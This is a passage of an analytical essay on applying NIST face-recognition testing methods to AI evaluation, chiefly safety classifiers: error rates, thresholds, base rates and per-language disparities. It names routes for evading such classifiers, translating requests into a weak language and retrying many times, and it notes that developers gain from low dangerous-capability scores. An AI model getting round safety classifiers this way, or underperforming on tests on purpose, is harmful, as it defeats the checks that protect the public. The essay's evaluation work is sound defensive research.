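NIST can compare face algorithms from different years because it keeps old photos and old software. A tester can store an open-weight model the same way and run it on new tasks years later. But once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can test it again. Statistical methods such as CAISI's can link old and new tests if enough models and tasks overlap, but they can't supply the old model's answers to new questions. Testing agreements could solve this by giving the government the right to rerun withdrawn models.

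Tests in both fields also become less useful over time. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) shows scores on academic face benchmarks leveling off as researchers explored the datasets extensively. CAISI's math tests already barely separate the leading models. NIST's remedy was to add harder photos, and AI testers can easily do the same with harder questions, provided they also run some older systems on the new material.

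Marcel2's complaint about slow government applies more to standards than to tests. NIST's first mask study took less than four months, and the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out within weeks of the models' releases. The standard on demographic differences took about four years, and few frontier models stay in the lead for even one year.

### Reasons to enter, and results with names

Face recognition companies enter NIST's tests because a good result helps them sell. Tests of dangerous abilities can reverse this incentive. A developer can expect restrictions if a test shows that its model has extensive knowledge of biological weapons, so it benefits from a low score. Voluntary entry should work better for tests of qualities that customers want, such as reliability or resistance to hijacking. The center's work with the General Services Administration could make good results on those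 tests worth money.

O'Brien argues that CAISI and private evaluators lack the time and access to test models rigorously for dangerous abilities. He recommends that Congress consider requiring secure access for outside evaluators as part of a federal standard. The face tests never needed such a law, but NIST offered developers something they wanted.

NIST's rule of publishing every result under the developer's name is easier to carry over and would take no new science. No comparable public rule covers American frontier models. CAISI evaluated four models by name in 2026, but their developers couldn't have refused, at least once the weights were public. A testing agreement could require publication, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker, if the developer were willing to sign it.

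### A safety classifier tested like a face algorithm

The face methods fit best where software produces a score and someone sets a threshold. AI companies use such software to block dangerous requests. A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks any request that scores at or above a threshold T. The two error rates are

$$\text{miss rate}(T)=\frac{\text{dangerous requests scoring below } T}{\text{all dangerous requests}}$$

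$$\text{wrongful block rate}(T)=\frac{\text{harmless requests scoring at or above } T}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

Some classifiers answer only "safe" or "unsafe", which would give a tester one point instead of a trade-off curve. To get a score, *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability that the classifier assigns to the first token of its answer.

*CT0* (2026) reports results for 2,000 dangerous requests and 210 harmless ones:

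| Method | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.3 | 11.1% | 6.7% (14 of 210) |
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.2 | 4.5% | 16.2% (34 of 210) |
| Fast classifier, with unclear cases sent to a slower one | 5.6% | 14.8% (31 of 210) |
| Slower classifier on every request | 3.5% | 14.3% (30 of 210) |

Sending unclear cases to the slower classifier halved the miss rate but more than doubled wrongful blocks, which the miss rates alone don't show. Lowering the fast classifier's threshold to 0.2 has almost the same effect. The differences between 30, 31 and 34 wrongful blocks are too small to mean much. The 6.7% is also imprecise, since 14 errors in 210 requests are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 11%.

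The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of impostors does in a face test. These 210 requests came from a set written to look dangerous, much as NIST pairs people of the same age, sex and origin. Ordinary requests would cause far fewer wrongful blocks, so a tester should report results for the two kinds separately.

The proportion of dangerous requests also matters. When unclear cases went to the slower classifier, 98.4% of the blocked requests were dangerous, but the test had almost ten dangerous requests for each harmless one. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the system would block more than 1,500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. No company could run a service like that, so an owner needs a much lower wrongful block rate, perhaps 0.1%. Under the rule of 30, measuring a rate that low takes about 30,000 harmless requests.

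Those requests should differ substantially from one another. Dai and colleagues found that the 15.6 million impostor comparisons in one popular face benchmark were equivalent to only about 2.7 million independent ones at a false match rate of 1 in a million. Similarly, a tester who rewords one harmless request a thousand times has far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

Live traffic can provide an estimate of how often classifiers block harmless requests, without anyone having to label the requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports the share of requests that classifiers refused in their first week of real use. If nearly all live requests are harmless, that share is close to the wrongful block rate. It doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through.

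Suppose a tester now sets the threshold so that the system blocks 0.1% of harmless requests in English, and applies it to two other languages. These figures are invented:

| | English | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 0.10% | 0.80% | 0.01% |
| Dangerous requests missed | 5% | 6% | 40% |

People who write in language B get eight times as many wrongful blocks as people who write in English. In language C the classifier rarely blocks harmless requests, but it misses 40% of dangerous ones. If each language had its own threshold, set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, the table would show no difference in wrongful blocks. The international standard's measure, the worst rate divided by the geometric mean, is 8.6 for wrongful blocks and 3.8 for misses.

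Anyone can translate a request into the language with the highest miss rate, whereas people can't easily change their faces to suit face recognition software. The 40% miss rate in language C is therefore a weakness for everyone, including people who have never heard of the language. For misses, the worst language matters more than the average. Wrongful blocks, however, affect the ordinary users of each language, so those rates describe how the system treats different groups.

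The owner could lower the threshold for language C alone. Grother and colleagues object to separate thresholds at borders because criminals would seek out the weakest checks. That objection is weaker here, because a single threshold already leaves a weak spot for attackers to find. Lowering the threshold would, however, cause more wrongful blocks for people who write in language C.

Error rates are worth reporting by profession as well as by language. A classifier that guards against biological weapons will mostly interrupt biologists. If biologists send 1% of all requests and receive all the wrongful blocks, an overall false positive rate of 0.1% means that the classifier blocks 10% of their harmless requests.

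Researchers have already done parts of such a test. *Exstill* (2026) compares classifiers on 72,229 items in six languages. Its own classifier had a false alarm rate of 9.8%, less than half that of a Qwen model that detected harm about as well. Comparing false alarm rates at nearly equal detection rates is the right method, but the developer ran this test itself, on public benchmarks.

*MrGuard* (2025) gives classifiers the same requests in several languages and counts how often the verdicts agree. Like NIST's digitally drawn masks, this method changes one thing and keeps the rest constant, as long as the translations are good. High agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate, because a classifier that blocks nothing would give the same verdict in every language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that responses to the same prompt were least predictable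 in languages such as Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, so a tester should try each request several times in those languages.

As with face recognition software, the threshold also needs checking after every update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies classifiers that read a model's internal activity and keep their old threshold after the model is updated. The paper divides the actual false positive rate by the target rate, so a value of 1 means the two still match. If the target is 0.1% and the updated system blocks 0.4% of harmless requests, the value is 4.

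Two difficulties remain. Testers can use fingerprints to confirm who is in a mugshot, but they have no similar way to confirm whether a chemistry question is dangerous. Wrong labels would inflate the measured miss rate, as they do in the face tests. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a miss rate of 5%, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A report on a safety classifier should therefore give the miss rate for several attempts as well as for one, as biometric standards do for error rates.

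### Whether measurement research should come first

Several recent papers argue that governments should invest in measurement before they rely on AI tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods for assessing AI risk generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision. Better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, because a regulator who can't tell whether a model is slightly or very dangerous has to assume the worse case. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for a formal theory of AI measurement, which would inform standards and regulation and help laboratories repeat each other's work.

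*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes publicly funding frontier benchmarks through institutes like NIST that have legal protection from the companies they test. This is nearly the opposite of Marcel2's proposal. The institutes would also recruit and pay leading professionals as evaluators.

*Measurement Without Validity* is the most critical of using tests too early. It treats weak evidence that a test is valid as a scientific problem in academic work, but as a "governance failure" when officials use the results for safety certification or regulation. But it accepts that current tests of AI agents roughly indicate what the agents can do, so it doesn't argue against running them.

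Others doubt that methods of measurement can mature without being used. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, draw on transportation, aerospace and drug development. They conclude that testers have to refine their metrics repeatedly and connect them to performance in the real world. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* recommends what defense and intelligence agencies should test, even though it describes misalignment as an unsolved scientific problem.

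The face tests give the second group good examples. In 2002, the government ran tests on visa photos before biometrics had an accepted way to calculate confidence intervals. Summarizing differences between demographic groups became a pressing problem only after NIST had measured them.

But the tests also support the argument for doing measurement research first. FERET began as a research program, and the testers borrowed the error trade-off curve from signal detection theory. For years they paired impostors at random, so a legal limit based on their early false match rates would have been badly wrong. Virginia's law shows that legislators can misuse even a mature test.

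On this evidence, governments should test frontier models now and publish the results with their uncertainty, but be slow to write pass marks into law. Marcel2's prizes could help, because outside experts may well write better questions than NIST's staff. Since a benchmark starts to lose its value once it is published, the funder would have to buy some of the questions and keep them secret.
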